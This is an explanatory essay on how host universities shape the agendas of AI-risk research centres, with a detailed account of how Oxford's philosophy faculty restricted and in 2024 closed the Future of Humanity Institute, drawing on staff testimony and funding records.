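# How host institutions constrained the agendas of university-based AI risk centres

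## How universities host research centres and what that can do to a research agenda

Research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) was a very small field in the 2000s, and several of its first groups belonged to universities. The best known, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), opened at the University of Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, initially for only three years. Groups at Cambridge and at the University of California, Berkeley followed in the 2010s. Some of their work was on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Independent non-profit organisations also worked on alignment, as did, later, the companies that build the most capable models.

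A university-based centre has its own name, director and mission, but is legally part of its university. The university, or the faculty or department acting for it, is the centre's host institution. It employs the staff, holds the money and approves the appointments. This arrangement could plausibly change a centre's research agenda, meaning the questions its members work on and how they pose them, but it is much harder to establish whether it did.

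| Organisation | Founded | Host or legal form | Main discipline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Philosophy, with mathematics, computer science and economics | Closed April 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute | 2018 | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Philosophy and economics | Closed 2025 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Cambridge, inside the Institute for Technology and Humanity | Mixed | Active |
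| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Cambridge, inside the same institute | Mixed, with much philosophy | Active |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | Computer science | Active |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2018 | Part of FHI until 2021, then an independent non-profit | Political science and policy | Active |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Independent non-profit | Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Active |
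| METR | 2022 | Independent non-profit since 2023 | Testing of AI models | Active |
| Safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | From the mid-2010s | Company employees | Machine learning | Active |

### From a funder's promise to a first day at work

The host's powers are easiest to see in a single appointment. For example, the director of a small Oxford centre might want to hire someone for three years to study how to make an AI system accept shutdown, and a foundation might be willing to pay.

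A host university has a say in a funding application before the foundation does. In the University of Oxford's science divisions, heads of department are responsible for reviewing and approving applications for research funding. If the head approves and the foundation agrees, the university must still decide whether to take the money. The criteria in its *Donations and research funding* allow only funding that will not influence the university's decisions, interfere with teaching and research, harm its reputation or involve it in anything illegal or unethical. "Reputation" is a broad term, and a head who found a topic embarrassing might try to use it as a reason to object. But the examples listed are crime, bribery, terrorism, tobacco and fossil fuels, which concern the source of the money rather than the research question.

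The next step is the contract, which the director cannot sign. At the University of Oxford, four officers have authority over research contracts (the Vice-Chancellor, the Registrar, the Chief Financial Officer and the Executive Director of Research Services), and each may delegate it. A central team does much of the work, negotiating and signing about 7,000 contracts a year, according to the university's job description for a *Research Contracts Administrator*. Other universities have similar rules. Loughborough University does not allow individual academics to accept research funding, according to its *Contract negotiation and approvals*. Its reasons are legal and financial risk, but its negotiators are also responsible for protecting the freedom to publish. Negotiation may therefore delay a grant but also secure a freedom to publish that the funder had not offered.

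Once a contract is signed, the university still has to set up the grant before the centre can spend the money. Two of Oxford's medical departments have published the steps, and a philosophy faculty would deal with the same central offices. According to the University of Oxford's *Overview of Awarded Grant Management*, the department's grants office checks the costing against the contract and sends it to Research Services, which reviews it and creates a project code. Research Accounts then loads the budget, after which the researcher receives the code. The clinical neuroscience department warns in the University of Oxford's *Research Award Set Up* that the process may take some time if it involves negotiating a contract.

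The director now needs a post, which under the University of Oxford's *Planning a recruitment* requires a business case, compliance with any local limit on headcount, and authorisation from the department, the division above it, or both. The centre must have funds for the whole contract before it appoints anyone, so a foundation that pays one year at a time can in effect fund only one-year jobs. Pay specialists then grade the post. For the most senior research grade, the case also goes to a university-wide panel, which meets monthly according to the University of Oxford's *Senior Appointments Panel (SAP)*. Oxford's division for mathematics and the physical and life sciences must approve both the job description and the membership of the selection panel before an academic post there can be advertised.

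Before advertising a job, the department should consider whether it would suit an existing employee whose contract is ending or whose post is at risk. If not, the department advertises for two to four weeks. A panel of existing staff with suitable experience, plus an outside expert where appropriate, recommends a candidate to the head of department. For posts shared with an Oxford college, the University of Oxford's *Joint appointment procedures* put the head or the head's nominee on the committee itself, though they also encourage members from other departments and from outside Oxford. If the chosen candidate needs a visa and the university's immigration staff can find no route, the panel turns to its second choice. The successful candidate starts work after references, pre-employment checks and a contract.

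In Oxford's model hiring timetable, the contract goes out in the seventh week after the advertisement opens. Any steps before the advertisement add to that time. A department may sometimes appoint without advertising when the grant names the person.

Most of these steps don't involve judging the research. The exceptions are the head's approval of the application, the business case, the wording of the job description and the panel's choice. At these steps the centre has to explain itself to people from an established discipline, and much depends on its academic legibility, meaning how readily that discipline's journals and appointment panels can recognise and judge the work. Few existing staff will have "suitable experience" in a new field, so the panel is likely to come from neighbouring disciplines.

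This sequence reflects current rules, which the University of Oxford changes often. The amendments listed in its financial regulations, *Council Regulations 1 of 2010* (2010), run up to August 2026, so a centre hiring in 2012 worked under earlier versions. The rules also do not show how often a head of department used the power to refuse, or why.

Hosts can also close centres, and the University of Essex's *Policy and procedures for approving and monitoring centres* (2022) states the terms unusually plainly. Centres at Essex report to a research committee every three years, and the committee recommends closing any that cannot bring the university financial or reputational benefits greater than their costs. Essex also regards any centre built around a single individual as "unsustainable". Several AI risk centres grew up around one founder, so a committee applying that rule strictly would have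 had grounds to object to them whatever they studied. A host can also close a centre without a formal review by letting staff contracts run out.

### Four channels of influence

These powers let a host affect a centre's agenda through hiring, publication norms, administration and the terms of funding.

Hiring is the most direct way for a host to influence a centre's agenda, because whoever fills the posts decides who will choose the questions. However, Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, reviewed research on how the governance of science changes its content and judged the influence of university management to be rather weak in most countries. Managers have few chances to interfere in recruitment or to dismiss academics, and the nature of scientific work makes it hard to direct a researcher's choice of problem. The point about dismissal applies much more to permanent professors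 than to staff at an AI risk centre. Where everyone is on a fixed-term contract, the host need only decline to renew, as Oxford did before FHI closed in 2024.

Publication norms come from disciplines more than from universities, but a host university applies them whenever a panel reviews a researcher's list of publications. Heinze and Muench (2016) recount the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's argument that referees mainly judge whether a paper is plausible and adds to what the discipline already knows, which tilts science towards refining existing knowledge. Gläser (2018), in *Accounting for field-specific research practices in surveys*, notes that the more a field depends on peer review, the more this affects a researcher's chances of advancing through non-mainstream work. A young philosopher worried about AI in 2008 might therefore have recast the worry as a problem in decision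 theory or ethics, which referees for philosophy journals knew how to assess, even if nobody in the faculty had asked for the change.

Administrative friction, the time and opportunities lost to a host's procedures, should in principle slow every project equally, reducing how much a centre does without changing what it works on. It changes the agenda only when it hinders some projects more than others, for example those that need engineers at short notice, large purchases of computing or an agreement with a company. Gläser and Laudel describe one study that came close to observing this effect. The sociologist Daniel Kleinman spent time in a plant-disease laboratory at an American university and showed that the university's handling of patents and licences could hinder the laboratory's collaborations. Because he observed only one laboratory, Kleinman could not say how far the research would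 have differed under other rules.

Gläser and Laudel describe funding as the main channel for exercising authority over research content. In the interview studies they review, scientists who depend on research councils report moving towards mainstream, low-risk and applied topics, partly because they expect referees to prefer them. They also resist by making their proposals appear to match a funder's priorities and by using existing grants to start new lines of work. An Australian study of medical research found that work funded by block grants, which scientists did not have to compete for, had a higher citation impact than work funded by competitive project grants.

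These findings do not apply directly to AI risk, because private donors paid for much of the field, and some of them wanted to fund questions that a research council would have thought eccentric. The host university decides which of a donor's conditions to accept, and its own plans can change after the gift. Under the University of Oxford's *Donor Charter*, when academic priorities change, the university will discuss with the donor other uses for a restricted donation (one given for a stated purpose).

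### Protected space

Protected space, a concept from the sociologist Richard Whitley and colleagues, links the four channels. It is the time for which researchers control resources and can pursue a question without having to show results. It varies in how long it lasts and how many resources the researcher controls. Whitley (2014), in *How do Institutional Changes Affect Scientific Innovations?*, argues that changes in who holds authority over research alter the amount of protected space and the flexibility of a field's intellectual standards, meaning how much unorthodox work its members will tolerate when they award funding and judge results. Both affect scientists' willingness to spend many years on unusual and risky projects.

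The evidence comes from a comparison of four innovations across several European countries. They were an ultracold state of matter called a Bose-Einstein condensate, the study of how biological development evolves, international tests of school pupils, and the computer analysis of large bodies of text. Each innovation's needs for careers, resources and evaluation depended on the kind of work it involved. The researchers found that reforms meant to make national systems more flexible had left many old rigidities in place and added new ones, including short-term funding.

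A host's procedures can reduce a researcher's protected space. Suppose a three-year grant starts at the award, the hire takes nine months, and the new researcher spends the last nine months applying for the next job. That leaves eighteen months for research, half of what the foundation meant to fund. A theorist with a laptop can still do something in that time, but an experimenter who must first assemble a team and a computing budget may decide not to begin. Gläser observes that scientists in other fields likewise avoid long projects if the results would arrive too late for the next funding or evaluation round. On this reasoning, a university with short contracts and slow purchasing would tend to favour conceptual work on alignment over experiments, even if nobody intended that.

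A centre can also be an attempt to enlarge protected space. By its own account, FHI aimed in part to shield a select group of researchers "from ordinary academic pressures". Studies that associate exceptionally creative research with small groups, autonomy and stable sponsorship lend this aim some support. Gläser and Laudel are sceptical of these studies, which identify what successful cases had in common but cannot show how any one condition produced the success.

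### Telling constraint from selection

If a centre in a philosophy faculty produces mostly philosophical work on AI, the host may have pushed it that way, but the founder may also have preferred philosophy, or the funder may have asked for it. Researchers trained as philosophers also tend to write philosophy wherever they work. The state of the technology would explain a good deal too, because before about 2015 there were few AI systems on which anyone could have run a useful alignment experiment.

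A host constrains researchers when it stops them from pursuing a question they would otherwise have pursued, or makes doing so too difficult. Selection happens when people who already prefer certain questions join a centre, or are hired because of that preference. Both can produce the same list of publications. They also overlap, because a hiring panel that rejects an applicant for working on the wrong topic is selecting staff and also constraining the centre's director.

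GovAI's history shows that a change of setting proves little by itself about what shaped a centre's agenda. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, started a research group at Yale in 2016 and another at Oxford in 2017. GovAI succeeded both in 2018, as part of FHI, and became an independent non-profit in 2021. GovAI says its central focus is now the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security. Independence may have contributed to that focus, but so may the enormous advances in general-purpose systems after 2021 and a change of director. In studies of national research policies, Gläser and Laudel also find the mistake of treating whatever came first as the cause.

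Asking the researchers does not settle the matter either because, as Gläser and Laudel point out, a survey that asks scientists how a rule changed their work collects their personal theories about the very question the study is meant to answer. In *From Effects of Governance to Causes of Epistemic Change* (2024), Gläser argues that attempts to trace the effects of particular governance instruments on knowledge have largely failed. Gläser proposes starting instead with a well-established change in research, reconstructing its causes, and determining how much governance contributed. Comparing types of organisation also helps. In *Where to Go for a Change* (2014), Gläser, Aljets and colleagues followed the same three innovations in universities and in public research institutes, so that the type of organisation varied while the science stayed the same.

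For AI risk centres, the most useful evidence is therefore specific and dated. Examples would be a host declining a funder's money for a named project, a faculty blocking a post that a director already had funds for, or a researcher dropping a topic and recording the reason at the time in a letter or minutes. Each case is stronger if another organisation then took up the same work, because that shows the work was feasible and somebody wanted it. General complaints about bureaucracy and resemblances between a centre's papers and its department's interests are much weaker evidence.

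A documented refusal by a host university does not by itself show that the university constrained a centre's research agenda. A freeze on all hiring, for example, limits how much a centre can do, but it affects the direction of research only if the people the centre couldn't hire would have worked on something different from those who stayed, or if the university made exceptions for topics it preferred.

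The record will also miss cases where nobody complained. Sociologists call research that someone wanted but nobody carried out "undone science", and they can usually identify it only because an interested party complained. In one American controversy, regulators required a separate test of each chlorinated chemical, and critics who wanted research on the whole class lost. The dispute is on record because those critics were organised and loud. If a postdoctoral researcher guesses that a panel will dislike a topic and never proposes it, there will be no record of it. A file without refusals could therefore mean that the host was permissive or that staff had learned what not to ask for.

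## How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, according to those involved

Nearly everything public about FHI's closure comes from people who worked there. The longest first-hand account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an oral history from some of its members by Anders Sandberg, a researcher who worked there from January 2006 until it closed. Sandberg warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The fullest account by an outsider is *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter by the journalist Tom Ough, who interviewed Bostrom and several former staff. Ough reports sharp criticism of both Bostrom and Oxford, but he is not a neutral observer. The publisher's description of the book containing the chapter, *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), mentions his own experience of working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or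 long-term potential.

The Faculty of Philosophy has not given its side. Its chair declined to talk to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with a general statement. The other accounts also draw on one another, so where they all agree, they may be relying on a single source. Ough takes several anecdotes from Sandberg's report, and the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website describes the faculty's role in almost the same words as Sandberg does.

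### Growth and a new chair

In its first years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. It received much larger grants after his book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of AI that surpasses human ability, became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave the biggest, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, the donation that funded the 2018 grant was then the largest in the faculty's history.

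In 2018 FHI also started a two-year Research Scholars Programme for promising young researchers and a scholarship scheme for doctoral students from across the university. Shortly before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Ough writes that by then FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, and that most of its staff were not philosophers.

Several former staff told Ough that relations with the faculty got worse after Chris Timpson became its chair in 2018. They may be right, but the date proves little, because the record grant and the new programmes arrived in the same year and both gave the faculty's administrators more appointments and payments to process. Any new chair would have inherited a much bigger FHI. One commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, passes on gossip that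 the trouble came largely from hiring many junior people quickly, which the university disliked. Another commenter calls this misleading, or at best a small part of the story.

In 2019, FHI staff listed possible threats to the institute's existence in a shared document and voted on them. One participant told Ough that many had suggested some form of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Bostrom also remembers things going wrong around this time. In Ough's earlier magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom describes a stream of new rules and procedures in 2019 and 2020, which he believes somebody introduced to slow FHI down.

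### The freeze on hiring and fundraising

According to Ough, FHI learned in late 2020 that it could not hire staff, take on new research scholars or raise money. Sandberg says the faculty imposed the freeze, whereas Ough attributes it to the university, and neither reproduces a letter or minute showing who decided or what reason they gave. FHI negotiated exceptions one at a time. One researcher with an offer from late 2020 was able to start in October 2021, but the Research Scholars Programme could not recruit a new group in January 2021.

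The hiring freeze was unusually damaging because FHI employed people on short contracts and extended only a minority of them. Sandberg says that it used contracts of two or three years because dismissing anyone at the university was practically impossible, and that it offered extensions to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. FHI therefore had to recruit constantly to stay the same size. If all 40 people at its peak had held such contracts, and FHI had extended 30% of them, about 12 would have been left after three years without recruitment.

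The ban on fundraising is harder to understand, because universities rarely turn away money. The philosopher Richard Chappell called it "extremely unusual" in a comment on Pablo's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a forum post that shared Sandberg's report. One innocent explanation is that FHI still had a large part of the 2018 grant unspent, and the faculty may have refused more money because it couldn't hire fast enough to use what it already held. Nobody from the faculty has said this was the reason, and former staff believed that both bans were meant to stifle their work.

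### Whether all of Oxford stopped hiring

Given the date of the freeze, another possible innocent explanation is that the whole university paused recruitment when Covid struck. If the freeze was only part of a general effort to save money, it would not be evidence of the faculty's attitude to FHI.

Oxford did announce a freeze. According to the BBC's *Coronavirus*, the vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, told staff by email that it would last for an initial 12 months because of financial uncertainty. Under the University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020), which took effect on 21 April, the freeze covered posts that the university paid for itself, but not research posts in the ordinary grades if external grants paid their whole cost. At least one other department used this exception that same month, when the Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences'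 *Recruitment Process during COVID-19* (2020) set out how to fill fully externally funded research posts.

The pandemic rules can't account for most of what happened to FHI. The general pandemic freeze began several months before the one that surprised FHI, and it restricted recruitment, not fundraising. It also treated full external funding as one of the grounds for approving a new post. FHI was funded mostly by outside grants, so most of its research posts should have been exempt. A former FHI researcher adds that the Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty and building, kept hiring researchers.

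Controls on administrative hiring may account for some of FHI's administrative difficulties with the faculty. A central panel had to approve new administrative posts and extensions of administrators' contracts, even when a grant paid for them. This would have affected the operations staff who handled FHI's dealings with the faculty. It would also have made it harder for the faculty to hire more administrators just as FHI was giving it more work than ever.

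### A donor's request and a resignation letter

FHI tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to argue to the vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that Oxford did not welcome this. Their account is plausible, because Oxford's own criteria rule out funding that influences its decisions. The vice-chancellor could easily have seen the request as pressure from a donor, even if FHI saw it as help from a friend.

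In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle in tone and serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that he delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university.

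The letter later reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meant but had set FHI back administratively by about a year. The letter is better evidence than most of what people have said since, because Cotton-Barratt was a senior insider and wrote it during the freeze, before there was a closure to explain. He hoped to improve FHI, and he was writing for colleagues who could check the letter against what they knew. But he was in a much better position to see Bostrom's mistakes than to see the faculty's.

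The Centre for the Governance of AI also left Oxford in 2021, taking FHI's largest team with it. The rest of FHI moved to Trajan House, an office on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar non-profits. FHI's staff had helped to start effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. University rules barred FHI's staff from using the building's nap room.

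The faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022, according to a former researcher who never heard the outcome. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June. The faculty seconded a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. By then, FHI's headcount had fallen back to what it was when Singh arrived in 2017. The institute also lost the ability to update its website during 2022.

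For a few months, it seemed that a new donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, might transform FHI's prospects. He was planning to give very large sums to work on humanity's long-term future, and FHI staff were among those who travelled to the Bahamas to meet his circle. His business collapsed in fraud in late 2022, which damaged the reputations of people associated with him.

### Suspension, clearance and closure

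On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, at 23, to a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human biology. In the email he claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur while describing how others would hear that claim. A critic, Émile Torres, had found the email, and Bostrom expected it to come out. In his apology he called the email disgusting and repudiated it. He also said he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to group differences in cognitive ability. Some of FHI's staff disapproved of how he had handled the matter.

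The university suspended Bostrom during an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. This left no one who could speak for the institute. Staff asked the university what would happen to them, but Ough was told that it refused to discuss this because it was a matter for the director. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that Oxford did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

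In late 2023, the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April. Bostrom, who was in the Alps working on a book, later told Ough that the news was a relief because he had expected the faculty to let FHI "bleed out".

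### Attempts to rescue the institute

FHI's senior staff spent much of this period looking for a way out, and considered four.

They discussed appointing a chief executive to run FHI while Bostrom continued to direct the research. This would have addressed the faults Cotton-Barratt described while keeping the same host. They also talked to the Faculty of Physics about a transfer, which would have separated FHI from the philosophers but kept it under the university's central rules on hiring and contracts. Joining one of Oxford's colleges would probably have changed more. The colleges employ their own staff, and the 2020 recruitment freeze did not apply to them. Finally, FHI could have left Oxford and become a spin-out with its own legal status.

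None of these plans came to anything. Ough reports that staff valued their association with Oxford and were reluctant to leave. Cotton-Barratt later suggested, in the discussion under Pablo's post, that FHI had at first benefited from Oxford's prestige and had since added more to it than it took. That prestige would have been very useful in 2005 to a small institute with strange-sounding interests. It probably mattered less by 2020, when FHI had a bestselling book, a large grant and an international reputation. Bostrom told Ough that he now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

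FHI staff suspected that the philosophy faculty had sabotaged the institute's transfer to physics. Ough reports the suspicion but cites no document, and no witness from either faculty, to support it. Someone close to FHI seems to have prepared to work outside Oxford before the institute closed. A company, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, was registered in Britain in August 2023, the month the university cleared Bostrom. Its director had worked at FHI or the Global Priorities Institute for some years, and by April 2024 Bostrom's website listed him as its principal researcher.

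### Bureaucracy and a clash of cultures

Sandberg describes the final years as "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, reports in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* that Bostrom spoke of administrative headwinds and pressure to conform.

The best-known evidence for their view is a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", which one of FHI's administrators invented and set equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Carrick Flynn, who worked in FHI's administration, commented on Pablo's post that the emails were his and that the number was not exaggerated.

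The story is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns a single grant, and neither Sandberg nor Flynn gives its date or value. Nobody has published the emails, so it is impossible to know how many were sent to chase a slow office and how many to deal with something FHI had left out. But if small grants regularly took anything like this much work, this could have affected research. The same 308 emails that would be bearable for a grant of £13 million would be absurd for one of £5,000, so a centre in this position would tend to stop seeking small sums for exploratory work.

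The conflict over paperwork reflected a difference in purpose between the faculty and FHI. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty would hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired 40 years later, hire another. He was caricaturing the faculty's thinking, but a faculty with a syllabus to teach does need to replace its specialists, while FHI had no teaching duties and meant to change subject whenever a more important one appeared. Sandberg says that FHI found it nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people from outside philosophy, and by then most of the work it wanted to do was outside philosophy.

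The faculty and FHI also measured success differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By the faculty's measure, a large institute that increasingly published in other ways, or not at all, brought a lot of work and limited credit. A scholar from another department had the impression that the philosophers did not have much regard for FHI, which is hearsay but fits Bowerman's description.

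Bostrom had described this mismatch much more kindly in a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints. He complains of Oxford's thousand meetings and thousand rules but also credits its inefficiency with leaving "spaces and hiding places" where odd things could grow. A reflection quoted on LessWrong makes a similar point, comparing Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole. If that is right, the trouble could have started without the faculty becoming more hostile. Procedures that had let a group of four go unnoticed became unworkable for a group of 40, and others at Oxford began to notice it.

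### FHI's own part in the breakdown

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees with much of this. He joined FHI in 2011, managed its dealings with the faculty for four years, and then became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, he wrote that Bostrom's incompetence in managing the relationship was probably the biggest cause of the outcome.

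Ó hÉigeartaigh's main evidence is his own experience with the faculty's head of administration. When he arrived, FHI's staff regarded the man as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to see him and arranged monthly meetings to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all the plans turned out to be possible, sometimes by following a procedure FHI had been ignoring or by telling someone who needed to know. FHI's habits had been causing the administrator a great deal of extra work. After the meetings began, the administrator regularly stayed late to help the institute meet deadlines, and on one Easter Monday he sorted out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

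This is the closest thing in the dispute to a controlled comparison, because FHI changed its behaviour while the faculty and the rules stayed the same. But it is Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of his own success, from a time when FHI was small. He doubts that the same approach could have worked later, once both sides had become entrenched.

He does not think that FHI should have given way on everything. He thinks Bostrom was right to be stubborn about intellectual independence, and that the consequences were sometimes worth accepting. But he thinks it was a mistake to be equally stubborn about fonts, expensive cups and procedures that would not have affected the research, because each quarrel used up goodwill that FHI needed for more important disputes.

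Ough's examples of FHI's offences are similarly minor. The faculty reproved staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Each lapse was too small to close an institute over, but an administrator who has to deal with dozens of them, from a group openly contemptuous of the process, will be reluctant to do it favours.

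Flynn said that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". He and Ó hÉigeartaigh may disagree less than they seem to. Flynn appears in a photograph of FHI's AI governance team from its launch in 2017, about two years after Ó hÉigeartaigh's time there, so they probably saw FHI's relationship with Oxford at different stages. Early carelessness by FHI could have led to the rigid treatment that later staff experienced as hostility.

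Ó hÉigeartaigh has said that his view may be coloured by his years at Cambridge trying to do similar things without Bostrom's power and influence, and by his frustration at seeing them wasted. But people with the opposite interest support his account. Sandberg, who blames the faculty for the closure, concedes in the same report that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford and was too slow to reorganise as it grew. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who thinks much of FHI's research was poor, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute. FHI's failings are therefore fairly well established, mostly by its own people, whereas the claims about the faculty's failings come from those who were fighting it.

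### The university's reason

Oxford told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its academic research and had decided to close FHI after such consideration. In its statement to Cherwell, it called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Neither statement gives a reason. The only reason on record comes through Bostrom, whom Oxford has not contradicted. He told Ough that the university said it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. When he asked whether the 1996 email had played any part, the university said it had not.

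Sandberg's report partly supports the official reason. He cites the faculty's "limited faculty administrative capacity for hiring" as one reason the 2018 grant went largely unspent. A philosophy faculty is not set up to run an institute bigger than itself, with biologists, software projects and dozens of short contracts to renew, and its office could have fallen behind without any malice.

But lack of capacity explains the 2020 freeze much better than it explains the decision of late 2023. By then FHI had lost its biggest team and its headcount had fallen to its 2017 level or lower, before its large expansion, so it should have been much less of a burden. Moving FHI to physics would have relieved the philosophers of the work entirely. If they obstructed that move, as FHI's staff suspected, they had some reason besides workload.

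Neither the email nor Bankman-Fried's fraud can have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. Oxford had also consulted Ó hÉigeartaigh about FHI's position in the university, and the options for changing it, before the email appeared. The two scandals may still have contributed to Oxford's decision to close FHI after long restricting it. By 2023 anyone at Oxford who wanted to save FHI would have had to defend it in public. The university's denial to Bostrom is not strong evidence against this, since it had just cleared him and could hardly have given the email as its reason.

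Whether Oxford shaped FHI's research agenda depends in large part on whether anyone in the faculty objected to the research itself. "Pressure to conform" suggests that they did. But in describing the final years, Sandberg complains of rigid rules, slow decisions and the two freezes, and mentions no topic that the faculty told FHI to drop. Oxford also did not avoid the subject afterwards. Within four months of the closure, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing. The lab had an entirely new staff and, as Ough puts it, paid much more obeisance to classical philosophy.

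## Which projects the Oxford institute pursued, changed or lost under its host's rules

A host can change what a centre works on without forbidding any topic. FHI's members have said that they took up certain subjects in the early years because they needed money and respectability, and that they later lost staff and at least one project because of Oxford's rules. The effect on their AI work depends on what they would have done otherwise, which is easier to judge for some projects than others.

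### Human enhancement and academic respectability

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and examined the ethics and social effects of technologies that improve human abilities. Miah (2006) described it in *Enhance Project* as a vast collaborative network funded through the European Union's Sixth Framework Programme. FHI and its neighbour, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, handled the work on cognitive enhancement, the improvement of faculties such as memory and attention.

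The EU had already decided it wanted research of this kind. Its 2004 work programme on science and society listed the enhancement of mental and physical capacities among its ethical topics, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Sandberg says FHI tried to deliver what the grant required while protecting some time for the questions that really interested its researchers. Gläser and Laudel found that scientists elsewhere similarly used existing grants to start new lines of work.

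In a LessWrong comment that Sandberg quotes, someone at FHI complained that a lack of unrestricted money forced the institute to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. The writer had some incentive to blame the funding, because the comment was partly an appeal to private donors, who might have taken FHI's scattered output as a reason not to give.

ENHANCE did little to divert FHI from its own interests. FHI had already said on its first website, in October 2005, that it would study how technology might change human beings, and Bostrom had belonged to transhumanist circles since the 1990s. The project led to several widely cited papers, and Sandberg kept publishing on enhancement after most of his colleagues had stopped. FHI wound the work down from about 2010 for two reasons that did not involve the faculty. It had come to think that catastrophic risks and AI mattered more,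 and the academic debate had settled into fixed positions.

The pressure to write academically legible papers was more general. Sandberg says members felt it strongly while money was short, and sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills and fit in with the academics around them. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. That is a lot for a director and three salaried researchers, even if unpaid associates contributed, and Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of it may have been written to satisfy grants.

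The need for respectable papers clearly took up time, but the same few people at FHI also worked on strange projects that would have done little for a conventional academic career. In November 2006 they helped to start Overcoming Bias, a blog about rationality. In 2007 they held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure into software, and a year later they published a roadmap for achieving it. Their 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks included AI among its topics.

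Faculty members from outside FHI also sat on its appointment panels. Sandberg says that this limited some of its choices, because candidates had to produce work that those members could understand. The panel we know most about interviewed Sandberg himself. Ough reports that he explained some neuroscience to the faculty's assessors, mentioned that he could design websites, and got the job. So a panel in a philosophy faculty was willing to accept an unusual candidate, at least at the start. But this one case doesn't show how many other candidates FHI never put forward because it expected the panel to reject them.

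### Who paid for the first decade

According to Sandberg, 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares match the sums he lists for the three sources, but they total 100% without counting the research grants FHI won from the EU, the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The omission matters because research grants are usually tied to a specific topic. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) puts the institute's budget at around £1 million a year by then and says academic grants supplied most of it.

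Sandberg's figures and the grants database of Open Philanthropy give the following picture of FHI's main income.

| Source | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Founding and running the institute |
| European Union | 2006–2008 | Not known | ENHANCE |
| Oxford Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2m, plus £225,000 from a private donor | Long-range technological change |
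| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Donations |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m | AI safety |
| European Research Council | By 2017 | €2m | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | Reserves and junior staff |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m | Research scholars, biosecurity, AI governance and other work |
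| Open Philanthropy | 2020 | $0.9m | Doctoral students |
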